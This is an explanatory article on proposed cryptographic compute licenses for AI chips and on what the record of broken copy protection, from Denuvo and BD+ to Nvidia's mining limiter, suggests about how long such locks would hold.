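# Compute licensing chips and the record of broken copy protection

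## Compute licenses on AI chips and the comparison with copy protection

A compute license is a cryptographically signed permission that an AI chip must hold before it will run, or before it will run at full speed. Engineers and policy researchers have published several designs for one. Most of the designs are meant to enforce a rule about who may use the chips, such as the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, or a possible future agreement to limit the largest training runs. As of December 2026, no chipmaker or government enforces a compute license on AI chips.

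Copy protection, which the industry prefers to call digital rights management (DRM), is much older than compute licensing. It covers technical measures that limit what a buyer can do with content, software or a device. For example, some game consoles run only games their maker has approved, and some engineering programs will not start until a license server, a computer that grants or refuses permission, approves the request. A compute license looks like another form of copy protection, and attackers have defeated many of the others. How well that history applies to AI chips depends on the details of both the old protections and the new one.

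### The parts of the chip that a license would use

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind, and the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is the usual example in the design papers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of leading models may use more than 100,000 such chips, and cites an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A rule covering only those chips would leave nearly every other computer unaffected, which is a large part of its appeal.

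Every such chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls how it behaves. Anyone who could replace the firmware with their own could change most of the chip's rules, so chipmakers protect it with digital signatures. The signer uses a secret private key to turn a message into a signature. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check whether the signature came from that private key and whether the message has changed since. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can derive the private key from the public one.

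Secure boot checks the chipmaker's signature on the firmware when the chip powers up, and the chip does not start if the check fails. Rollback protection adds a counter that only goes up, so that the chip rejects an old version with a known flaw even though its signature is genuine. All these checks depend on the root of trust, a small part of the chip that is assumed to behave correctly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100's root of trust rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. A chip with such keys can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs, which can be checked remotely.

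Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where several customers share one company's machines and each wants evidence that nobody has interfered with its work. A compute license needs the same features. Chip security has mostly existed to protect the user, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, but under a licensing rule the user may be the attacker and has physical possession of the chip.

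### Offline licensing, step by step

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, proposed offline licensing in a 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. "Hardware-enabled governance mechanism" and "on-chip governance mechanism" are now the general names for any feature of an AI chip or its firmware that enforces or verifies rules on its use. The chip needs no network connection because the license is a signed message for that one chip, and the owner can bring it there by any route. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the clearest account of the licensing exchange. It proposes spreading thousands of independent license checks across each chip. The exchange for a single check goes as follows.

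1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero and generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the authorizer, the body that decides who may use the chip.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license valid for that nonce alone, using a private key that it keeps away from the chip, and sends the license back.
4. The chip checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the license is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
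5. Each operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the chip halts until it receives a new license.

The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Withholding a license still works on such a chip. The nonce prevents the owner from using one license twice. Petrie calculates that the chance of a new 128-bit nonce matching any of some 36 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10^25. The chip contains no secret worth extracting because it stores only a public key, which can be used to check a license but not to write one.

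*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that would need only a firmware update and uses serial numbers in place of random ones. The license is a small file containing the chip's identity number, the license's own number and the number of clock cycles it permits. The chip accepts the file only if the signature is genuine, the identity matches, the license number is higher than any it has used before, and the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance). The paper's sample license grants 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

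If licenses use serial numbers, a regulator can issue many in advance, but an owner can also hoard them in case approvals stop. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for attestations that earlier licenses have been spent before they grant more. If licenses use random numbers (nonces), an owner cannot get a license for a number the chip has not yet generated, but every renewal requires a round trip to the authorizer.

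The size of the allowance involves a similar trade-off. If it lasts only a few days, the authorizer can stop a chip within days, but the owner of 100,000 chips needs at least 100,000 new licenses every few days, and a breakdown at the authorizer stops the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Petrie would make licenses last days rather than hours, to leave time to restore a lost connection or deliver licenses by satellite or on a storage device.

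O'Gara and colleagues, following the RAND paper, divide a compute licensing scheme into licenses, meters and throttling actions. The meter can count clock cycles, but it could instead measure energy drawn, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, and the H100 already has counters for several of these. Petrie prefers clock cycles because they come closest to measuring hours of use and every AI chip can count them. The throttling action is what the chip does without a valid license, and it can apply to all of the chip's functions or to just one, such as memory transfers.

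In both of Petrie's designs, a chip without a valid license stops. In the RAND version, Ansari reports, a GPU whose license has expired slows to 1% of its computational performance. The difference is slight for anyone who wants to train a large model, because a job that takes a licensed cluster a month would take the same cluster more than eight years without a license. Making up the loss would require a hundred times as many chips.

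*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) gives an example of the intended use of offline licensing. Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a company in India, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Ordinary export controls act at the sale, so they no longer have any effect at this point. With offline licensing, Nvidia or the US government could refuse further licenses, and the chips would become useless once the current allowance ran out.

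The protocol does not specify who the authorizer is. Petrie argues against letting chipmakers decide, because they have a conflict of interest over refusing their own customers, and suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. Castro, a critic of the whole idea, thinks foreign buyers, including close allies, will resent any arrangement that lets Washington shut down their computers, an objection that applies whether or not anyone breaks the licensing system.

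### Licenses, location checks and proofs of computation

People often confuse a compute license with two other mechanisms that use much of the same hardware. One is a location check, which only produces information. The chip sends signed replies to servers in known places, and the reply times give an estimate of its location. The chip runs at full speed wherever it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defending such checks against the charge that they are kill switches, stresses that the software could not disable a GPU or change its performance.

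A proof of computation is a signed statement about the work done, such as how much computing a training run used, which data went into it, or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discuss such proofs as "verification" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They want the chip to produce the proof inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, so that a regulator can rely on the proof without seeing the developer's model or data.

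A regulator could combine all of these, for instance by refusing to renew the license of a chip that does not report its location. But only the license can stop someone from using the chip, so only the license gives the user an immediate reason to break it. Fooling a location check produces a false record, which an inspector may still contradict by visiting the building.

The measures in the news in late 2026 are location checks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-center GPUs will have to prove where the hardware is. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, also concerns tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

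Hardware-enforced licensing is further off. Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and classed it as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses to unlock processor functions. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to secure AI chips well enough for on-chip governance.

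### The argument from copy protection

That April, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) responded to the RAND and CNAS reports by observing that their central idea was not new. Rohlf argues that hardware licensing of GPUs sounds like DRM because it is "conceptually very similar in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation." The blunt form of the argument based on this comparison is that compute licenses will fail for three reasons: they share their design with copy protection, people have often circumvented copy protection, and the people who would attack compute licenses are stronger than those who attacked copy protection.

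As the first premise states, compute licensing resembles copy protection. In both cases, a company sells a device, but someone other than the buyer decides what is permitted, and a component inside the device has to enforce those decisions against its owner. The owner can work on the device in private for as long as they like.

One large difference from copy protection is that computation cannot be copied the way a film or song can. Once one person extracts a clean copy of a film, the copy spreads and the locks on everyone else's players stop mattering. By contrast, an unlocked chip in one data center does nothing to speed up a locked chip in another. Knowledge of how to unlock the chip can still spread, and the damage that does depends on whether the same method works on other chips.

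Rohlf's evidence for the second premise, the record of circumvention, comes from trusted execution environments. Researchers have found many flaws in them over the years, including side channels (leaks of secret information through such things as timing or power use), mistakes in cryptographic design, and the memory bugs common in software written in C. This evidence is directly relevant because Nvidia offers one of these environments on its GPUs, and Rohlf names it as a possible platform for licensing.

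The record of broken copy protection shows that flaws are common in components of this type, but not that the protections are often defeated in practice. A flaw that a university group demonstrates and the manufacturer fixes in the next update differs from one that lets thousands of owners ignore a restriction for years. Lists of broken protections also tend to omit the ones that nobody broke, because those make no news, so it is hard to say how often protections fail.

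Rohlf's third premise is that the adversary is a state, above all China. A state can acquire the chips in quantity, study the firmware for weaknesses, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who write it. Rohlf expects such an opponent to spend far more on breaking a compute license than anyone has spent on unlocking an iPhone, and takes China's plans for more than 18 semiconductor projects in 2024 as a sign of how much it will spend to get around the controls.

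It is hard to dispute that a state has the means to break the lock, but less clear that it would use them for that. Rohlf also observes that if some equally capable GPUs come without the mechanism, an adversary will use those. Rented, smuggled or domestically made chips would also work. These alternatives are a serious problem for the policy, but they would leave the lock unbroken and give the adversary a reason to attack something else.

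Not all designers aim to stop a determined state. Petrie takes as the main opponent a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars, and treats an open attack by a government as the more ambitious case. The goal is also to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so a laboratory that unlocked three chips at great expense would not have defeated the system.

Rohlf argues that an implementation "must be near perfect to provide long term value", but would accept a weakness that is extremely costly to exploit, with a cost that grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. If finding a way to unlock the chips costs a fixed sum *F* and applying it costs *c* per chip, unlocking *n* chips costs *F*/*n* + *c* each. A software flaw common to every chip makes *c* almost nothing, so even a very expensive discovery becomes cheap when spread over enough chips. If each chip holds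 its own secret and the attacker needs special equipment to extract it, *c* stays high however many chips there are. The argument from copy protection is therefore much stronger against licenses that a shared software flaw can break than against those that require extracting a secret from each chip.

### The reply from devices that have held up

CNAS had addressed the comparison before Rohlf wrote. Its report's section on the track record of similar technology cites the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in iPhones that guards the phone's encryption keys. Rohlf concedes that the Secure Enclave "has largely held up to various attacks in recent years." CNAS also cites the mechanisms that keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, Google's remote checks that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and video games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent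 cheating.

These examples are not equally good evidence. Google owns the chips it checks, so its experience shows that attestation works in very large data centers but is little guide to how it would work against a hostile owner. The Secure Enclave mostly protects the phone's owner against other people. It is useful evidence about attackers who physically hold the device, such as thieves, but the ordinary user does not want it to fail. The limits on iPhone applications and the checks in games are closest to a compute license, because there the user may well want the check to fail. However, attackers gain little by breaking them. Rohlf makes this objection to the iPhone example, arguing that a jailbreak, the removal of Apple's restrictions, does far less harm than a broken export control, and that attackers will invest more in breaking the export control.

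CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and it calls for investment in hardening them before anyone relies on them for export controls. It also distinguishes between settings where attackers spend little and fear discovery, settings where they spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and settings where they do not care who knows. In the first two, a tamper-evident chip, on which interference leaves lasting traces, might be enough if inspectors visit from time to time. Only the third requires a chip that is close to tamper-proof. Ansari similarly argues that an attack should leave evidence and, for all but states, cost more than compliance, and compares this goal to the way nuclear inspectors work.

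The two sides agree on more than the slogan about DRM suggests. Neither trusts existing chips to withstand attacks by a state, and both care about what an attack costs across thousands of devices. They disagree about whether a few years of engineering can fix this weakness, and about how useful the protection is if it stops only some attackers.

The history of copy protection can help with that disagreement if it covers more than whether each lock was broken. Hold time, the period from a protection's release to its break, may be short if measured to the first public demonstration and much longer if measured to when a cheap method reaches ordinary owners. Some breaks were class breaks, which work on every device of the same design, while others had to be repeated on each device. Makers could sometimes restore a broken protection by changing its keys, software or hardware, a property known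 as renewability. It is an open question how well that would work when the chip's owner prefers the broken version.

The motives of attackers and chipmakers matter as much as the engineering. Comparing earlier attackers with a state adversary requires some idea of what they wanted and could spend, and of whether any lock has survived an owner with both a laboratory and a strong reason to break it. Evidence of tampering might deter some owners whom the lock itself could not stop. Castro complains that on-chip controls add cost without adding anything for the customer. If so, chipmakers have little reason to build more than the law demands, unless, as Petrie suggests, a sound lock lets them sell to buyers whom export rules now exclude.

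## When a protection counts as broken

How long a protection holds depends on what counts as a break, and at least four events could count. A researcher may defeat the lock on one device in a laboratory. Someone may publish a method that other skilled people can repeat. A company or a hobbyist may turn the method into a cheap product that anyone can use. Finally, so many people may use such a product that the lock no longer does what its buyer paid for. These events can be years apart, and some protections never reach the last one.

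For example, hackers defeated the Content Scramble System, the lock on film DVDs, long before 2007. Yet in May of that year, the Los Angeles Times (2007) put North American DVD sales at more than $16 billion and observed that even a broken lock can be enough to "keep honest people honest." Hollywood had also fought to keep copying programs off the shelves of mainstream retailers. The sales figure doesn't show what the studios would have earned with a sound lock, but it shows that a business can survive for years after its protection fails.

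Even a very weak lock can work if nobody attacks it. In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson recalls working in 1981 for a company that sold stock control systems to shops. Every few months the software displayed a fault number and asked the customer to call technical support. The number was an encrypted form of the customer's license number, and a caller who gave the right company name received a password that kept the system going for another few months. This was offline licensing, four decades before anyone proposed it for AI chips. Anderson writes that any customer who understood the scheme could have defeated it, but it worked fine in practice because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who made the call. A weak lock on AI chips would lack this protection, because the owner of 10,000 restricted chips would know what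 the message meant.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

Denuvo, owned by the security company Irdeto, is software that publishers add to PC games to stop anyone from altering the program to remove the check that the player has paid. A "crack" is an unauthorized patch that removes the protection. Crackers have usually had to work on one game at a time, so Denuvo has a separate hold time for each game. According to McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, Denuvo was for a long time the only way to be sure that a big new release would not appear on pirate sites within minutes.

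Denuvo runs on the player's own computer, and Anderson expects that kind of protection to fail. Unless some critical part of a program runs where the attacker cannot copy it, such as on a remote server, "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually." Publishers care about how long that takes. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to estimate the monetary value of the delay in a study for *Entertainment Computing*.

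Volckmann analyzed 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online store for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from user review and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, and then compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games whose protection was still intact. The comparison is fair only if crackers did not favor games that would have sold unusually well or badly anyway. Volckmann looked for such a pattern and found none. According to heise's *Games*, neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others.

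Games cracked in the first week after release lost about 20% of their revenue. Those cracked after six weeks lost about 5%, and after twelve weeks the loss was close to zero. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected around 15% of revenue on average across all the games. Volckmann says "there is little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*). Several large publishers, including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix, already remove it some months after launch.

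The estimates are rougher than they look, because reviews and player counts are imperfect stand-ins for revenue. All 86 games had Denuvo at launch, so comparing them cannot show how many customers stayed away because of Denuvo itself, which many players dislike and blame for slowing their games. But the timing result is plausible, since most games earn much of their money soon after release. It means that a publisher could have every game cracked in week thirteen and still get everything it paid for, even though a list of broken protections would record each game as a failure.

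By that standard Denuvo did much worse in 2025 and 2026. At the end of 2025, pirates produced a general bypass that answers Denuvo's checks instead of removing them, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The bypass needs such deep access to the user's computer that some players refuse to install it, so demand for cracks continues. Much of the supply comes from an anonymous cracker known as voices38. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* (2026) credits voices38 with at least 33 games between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026, and its headline gives an average cracking time of nine to ten days.

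That average appears to be the time between one crack and the next, since the 294 days between the two dates divided by 33 games is about nine. It does not measure how long each game had been on sale. Similarly, InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that crackers broke six games within a day in early September, but most of the six were old. One of them, *Mortal Kombat 1*, came out in 2023, and on Volckmann's estimates a crack three years after release costs the publisher almost nothing.

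Two other cases in the same report matter more because the cracks came within the twelve weeks of protection that publishers pay for. Capcom's *Pragmata* was cracked after about a month, and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale. The reports do not include the number of new releases that stayed uncracked for those twelve weeks, so the share of games that Denuvo still protects for long enough is unknown.

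On September 14, 2026, Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a California federal court over at least 26 games, seeking damages and an order against future cracks. The cracker replied on Reddit that everything would continue as normal. By the end of the month one cracking group had shut down, but Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, reports that new cracks kept appearing.

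### BD+ and the ten-year forecast

Anyone who proposes a lock has to guess in advance how long it will hold, and the guess about BD+ is one of the few on record. BD+ was the second layer of protection on Blu-ray discs, added on top of an encryption system called AACS that hackers had already defeated. Each BD+ disc carried a small program that ran on the player, checked it for tampering, and only then supplied the data needed to repair parts of the film that the studio had deliberately scrambled. A studio could put a new program on each new disc, so breaking one version would not necessarily break the next. This was a major reason the film studio 20th Century Fox chose Blu-ray over its rival, HD DVD.

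In July 2007 the media analyst Richard Doherty predicted that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years" and that any break would affect only "one film and one player." Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* (2007) took the remarks from a forum post about an article in a trade magazine. Fox's first BD+ discs went on sale that October, according to Digital Trends.

The following month SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold disc-copying software, released a test version that could copy some BD+ discs. BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* noted that users had trouble with five films, which made up most of the BD+ titles then available, and that the copies played only under narrow conditions. In January 2008 a Fox representative still maintained that nobody had compromised BD+. When asked how high-definition copies of Fox films had reached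 the internet, the representative pointed out that the same films were on sale in Europe as HD DVDs.

Whether Fox was right depends on the meaning of "compromised". Someone had copied BD+ discs, but nobody yet had a clean, general way to remove the protection. The films leaked anyway through a format with weaker protection, so in one sense it hardly mattered whether BD+ was broken. Rohlf warns of the same problem with equally capable GPUs that come without a license.

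The argument ended in March 2008, when SlySoft's commercial product began removing BD+ from most titles. Bender (2008), in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes*, reported that the product had faults with a couple of films and failed completely on the newest, *Hitman*, which seemed to carry a revised version of BD+. bit-tech's *SlySoft breaks BD+ DRM* (2008) quoted SlySoft's head of high-definition technology as saying that the company was awaiting new versions of BD+ "rather relaxed".

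That confidence was also somewhat misplaced. In May 2008 the film *Jumper* came out with a new version of BD+ that SlySoft needed several months to defeat, and other versions followed. In July 2009, according to Slashdot's *BD+ Resealed Once Again* (2009), there were 19 films that nobody could copy, and only full-time professionals working for profit were beating BD+ consistently. BD+ lasted between about a month and about six years, depending on which event counts as the break.

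| What became possible | Date | Time since the first discs |
|---|---|---|
| A test version of SlySoft's product copies some discs, with faults | November 2007 | about a month |
| SlySoft's finished product removes BD+ from most titles | March 2008 | about five months |
| Hobbyists play the earliest discs using only free software | November 2008 | about a year |
| A second developer's program handles every disc released so far | October 2009 | two years |
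| Volunteers publish free BD+ software that other programmers can build on | December 2013 | about six years |

None of these reaches ten years. March 2008 probably mattered most to Fox, because by then a customer with no technical skill could buy a working product. Doherty's other prediction, about one film and one player, failed at the same time. The revised versions did limit the damage by protecting new films, though not old ones, for months at a stretch. Bender thought this kind of delay might be the whole value of BD+.

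Doherty spoke three months before the first BD+ disc went on sale, when attackers had nothing to work on, so the forecast could rest only on the design. A design can indicate what kind of work an attacker would have to do, but how long a protection holds also depends on how many capable people try to break it and who will pay them. SlySoft already had customers waiting. Compute licenses are at an even earlier stage than BD+ was in July 2007, with no working prototype, so a forecast of how long they will hold would be about as unreliable as Doherty's.

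### Breaks that nobody announces

We can date the breaks of Denuvo and BD+ because the attackers wanted everyone to know about them. SlySoft was advertising a product. Hobbyists, as Anderson describes, compete for recognition from other hobbyists by trying to be the first to post an unprotected copy of a new program. For protections like these, the first public break probably came soon after the first break of any kind.

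Apple's protection of the iPhone has a good public reputation, which even Rohlf grants in the case of the Secure Enclave. But several companies are paid to get into locked phones for the police. They have a strong reason to keep their methods secret, because Apple would fix the weakness if it learned the details.

The best-known case began in early 2016, when the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. In March the FBI dropped the request because an outside firm had found a way in. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. The FBI did not tell Apple how the method worked, and the firm's name, Azimuth Security, became public only in 2021, when the *Washington Post* reported it. The iPhone 5c had no Secure Enclave, so the case does not show a weakness in that component.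 But by 2018 the American company Grayshift was selling police forces a device for $15,000 or $30,000 that could unlock newer iPhones, including models with a Secure Enclave.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many months any given iPhone held before someone found a way in. A leaked list of supported phones from Cellebrite, an Israeli company in the same business, showed that in April 2024 the company could not yet unlock iPhones running the latest versions of Apple's software, although it could unlock many with older software. This suggests that Apple is often ahead of these companies on its newest software but behind on phones that have not received it. A phone owner who wants to stay secure will install the update, but a chip owner trying to escape a compute license would have no such motive.

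A hold time taken from public reports is therefore an upper limit. The true time may be much shorter, especially if the attacker gains a lot by keeping the break secret. A state that had unlocked a stock of restricted AI chips would have strong reasons to do so. If it announced the break, the chipmaker would fix the weakness in later chips, and the United States might tighten its controls and investigate how the chips left the country. Five years without a reported break would therefore be weaker evidence of strength for compute licenses than for a game's copy protection.

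A police laboratory can keep a method secret because it uses the method on one phone at a time, but a project that runs 10,000 unlocked chips has to share at least the method's results with engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom may talk. A secret break is therefore more likely to go unnoticed for long on a few hundred chips than on the larger numbers that designers of compute licenses worry about.

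### How long a lock on an AI chip would have to hold

A game publisher needs Denuvo's protection to last about twelve weeks. How long an AI chip's protection needs to last depends on how long the chip remains worth using, and the companies that buy the chips and the investors who fund those companies disagree about that.

Large technology companies have to estimate in their accounts how long they will use their servers, because they spread the cost over those years. Alphabet and Microsoft settled on six years. In early 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic and that the longer estimates were inflating profits. The same month CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said customers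 had booked all of its A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

Burry and CoreWeave may both be right. A chip can lose most of its resale value in three years, as faster ones arrive, and still do useful work in its sixth. For a compute license, working life is a better guide than resale value, particularly because the people the license is meant to stop often cannot buy the faster chips. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the A100 and other chips to China. A laboratory with no legal access to newer chips will still want A100s after an American company has lost interest in them.

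In a simple model, the value of a chip's computing falls in a straight line from its level on the day of sale to zero after *L* years, and the lock holds for *h* years. The share of the chip's total value left for the attacker is then (1 − *h*/*L*)². If the chip lasts six years, a lock that holds for twelve weeks protects less than 8% of the value, one that holds for a year protects about 31%, and one that holds for three years protects 75%. If the chip lasts only three years, a single year of protection covers 56% of the value. The real decline is unlikely to be a straight line, but any gradual decline gives the same general result. A lock that held only as long as Denuvo did, even in its best years, would protect very little of an AI chip's value.

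A break also affects past sales more with chips than with games. If a game is cracked in week thirteen, the publisher keeps the money customers have already paid, but a break in a chip's third year can unlock every unit of that design already in use and those still being made. If a chipmaker sells a design for two years and each unit is useful for six, the lock has to hold for eight years from the first sale to protect the last unit for its whole useful life. Few consumer protections have lasted that long after release, though the lock on Microsoft's Xbox One console lasted about twelve years.

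Complete protection has to last eight years, but a policy may need less. A government that wants to keep a rival a year or two behind in training the largest models cares most about the newest chips, and by the time a design is four years old, most of that training will run on newer ones. A break in year four would then do relatively little to weaken the policy's limits on training. It would matter more for running existing models, because older chips remain useful for that and a large number of them can make up for their lower speed.

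## Locks on processors: the closest precedents

Unlike Denuvo and BD+, which protect content, a compute license restricts the use of a physical chip. Such locks are less common, but Nvidia, Intel and IBM have all put them on processors, with very different results.

### Content and use

A film studio loses if any copy of its lock fails, because people can then copy the unlocked film. Nobody can copy an unlocked chip, so an authorizer does well enough if most of its locks hold. If a company holds 100,000 locked AI chips and unlocks one, it gains 0.001% of the computing it wanted. To gain a tenth, it has to unlock 10,000.

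The authorizer is much better protected when an attack takes work on every chip. Petrie expects that some attacks on a firmware-based license would need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari calls it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. An unlocked chip is also a physical object that an inspector can find and count.

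The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because a licensing scheme also involves information that can be copied. Software that unlocks a chip spreads as easily as a film. The authorizer's private signing key is just a number, and anyone who obtained a copy could write valid licenses for every chip. A trained AI model is also a file, so a laboratory that gets 10,000 chips working for three months can keep the model it trained after the chips stop again. Even a brief failure of the licensing scheme can therefore defeat its purpose.

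The lessons of copy protection about shared software flaws and leaked keys therefore apply to AI chips almost unchanged. In copy protection, a single break anywhere defeats the protection everywhere, but this holds for AI chips only if the break takes the form of software or a key.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for compute licensing on a large number of GPUs is a limit Nvidia placed on its gaming cards in 2021. At the time, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, known as miners, to do a long, repetitive calculation that GPUs do well. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that a miner could earn about $15 a day from one top-end card. Miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and gamers found stores sold out.

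On February 18, 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver for its next graphics card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. A driver is the software a computer uses to control the card. Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that miners would get a separate line of cards with no display outputs. Nvidia had its own reasons for splitting the market. After the previous mining boom, miners had sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones, and gamers can't use cards without display outputs.

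Smith and Cutress called the limiter driver-based DRM and doubted that it would work for long, because miners would need to defeat only one driver. Nvidia's publicity director for its gaming cards said that the limiter relied on more than the driver. TechPowerUp quoted the director as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it.

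The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia published a driver for software developers that left out much of the limiter, and two German websites found that the card mined at full speed with it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the handshake did not help because Nvidia had signed the driver, so the card accepted it. A signature does not show whether the issuer meant to release the software. Nvidia withdrew the file, but copies were already in circulation, and the driver had no expiry date.

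The faulty driver did limited damage because it worked only on Windows, while most large mining operations ran Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked. Nvidia then changed the RTX 3060 cards it shipped from mid-May so that they would reject the driver, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Cards already sold stayed as they were. In late May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (the hash rate is the speed of mining). Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter would not apply to cards customers had already bought. Nvidia could hardly have limited those cards, because miners would have kept the old drivers.

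Attackers partly bypassed the limiter on the new cards in under three months. On August 15, a new version of the NBMiner mining program raised the cards' speed from 50% to 68–70% of the full rate, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Klotz, in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*, calculated that an RTX 3060 Ti with the partial unlock would still take nearly 290 days to earn back its price. A rival card without Nvidia's limiter would have taken 248 days at the eBay prices of the time, so the high price of all cards was discouraging miners more than the limiter was.

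In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems. Nvidia confirmed that the group had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information, and the group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Its first demand, reproduced in Sophos' *Ransomware with a difference* (2022), was for an update removing the limiter from every card in the series, rather than for money. The group threatened to publish Nvidia's hardware files if Nvidia refused. Meanwhile, it was offering to sell its own unlocking software, which would have been worthless if Nvidia had agreed.

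Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, could not think of another incident with "such odd, non-cash demands" and thought this might be the group's first serious venture, according to The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022). A few days later the group also demanded that Nvidia permanently publish its drivers' source code. It said that it held the limiter's source code and that "any developer with a good brain" could use what it had already leaked, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022). The leaked files also included two of Nvidia's expired signing certificates, which other criminals soon used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's.

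Nvidia kept the limiter, but on May 7, 2022, NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a full unlock for most of the limited cards. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed that the company kept its method secret so that Nvidia could not fix the weakness. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the company can say whether the stolen code helped. On May 19, NiceHash restored 90% of the speed of cards with the newest version of the limiter, which had come out that year, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

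By then it mattered less, because mining profits were falling and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reported that the price and supply of graphics cards were better than ever. On September 15, 2022, Ethereum changed how it confirms transactions and stopped needing miners.

| What happened | Date | Time since the first limited card |
|---|---|---|
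| Nvidia publishes a driver without much of the limiter | March 2021 | under three weeks |
| New RTX 3060 cards refuse that driver | mid-May 2021 | about eleven weeks |
| Mining software restores up to 70% of full speed | August 2021 | nearly six months |
| Thieves demand that Nvidia remove the limiter | February 2022 | a year |
| NiceHash restores full speed on most models | May 2022 | just over fourteen months |
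| Ethereum stops needing miners | September 2022 | nearly nineteen months |

For cards released in late May 2021, the limiter halved mining speed for about twelve weeks, cut it by some 30% for the next nine months, and had no effect for the last four months. A miner who always used the best available software would have lost about a quarter of the card's speed on average, half of what Nvidia intended. The share of income lost was probably larger, because mining paid better in the early months, when the limiter was most effective.

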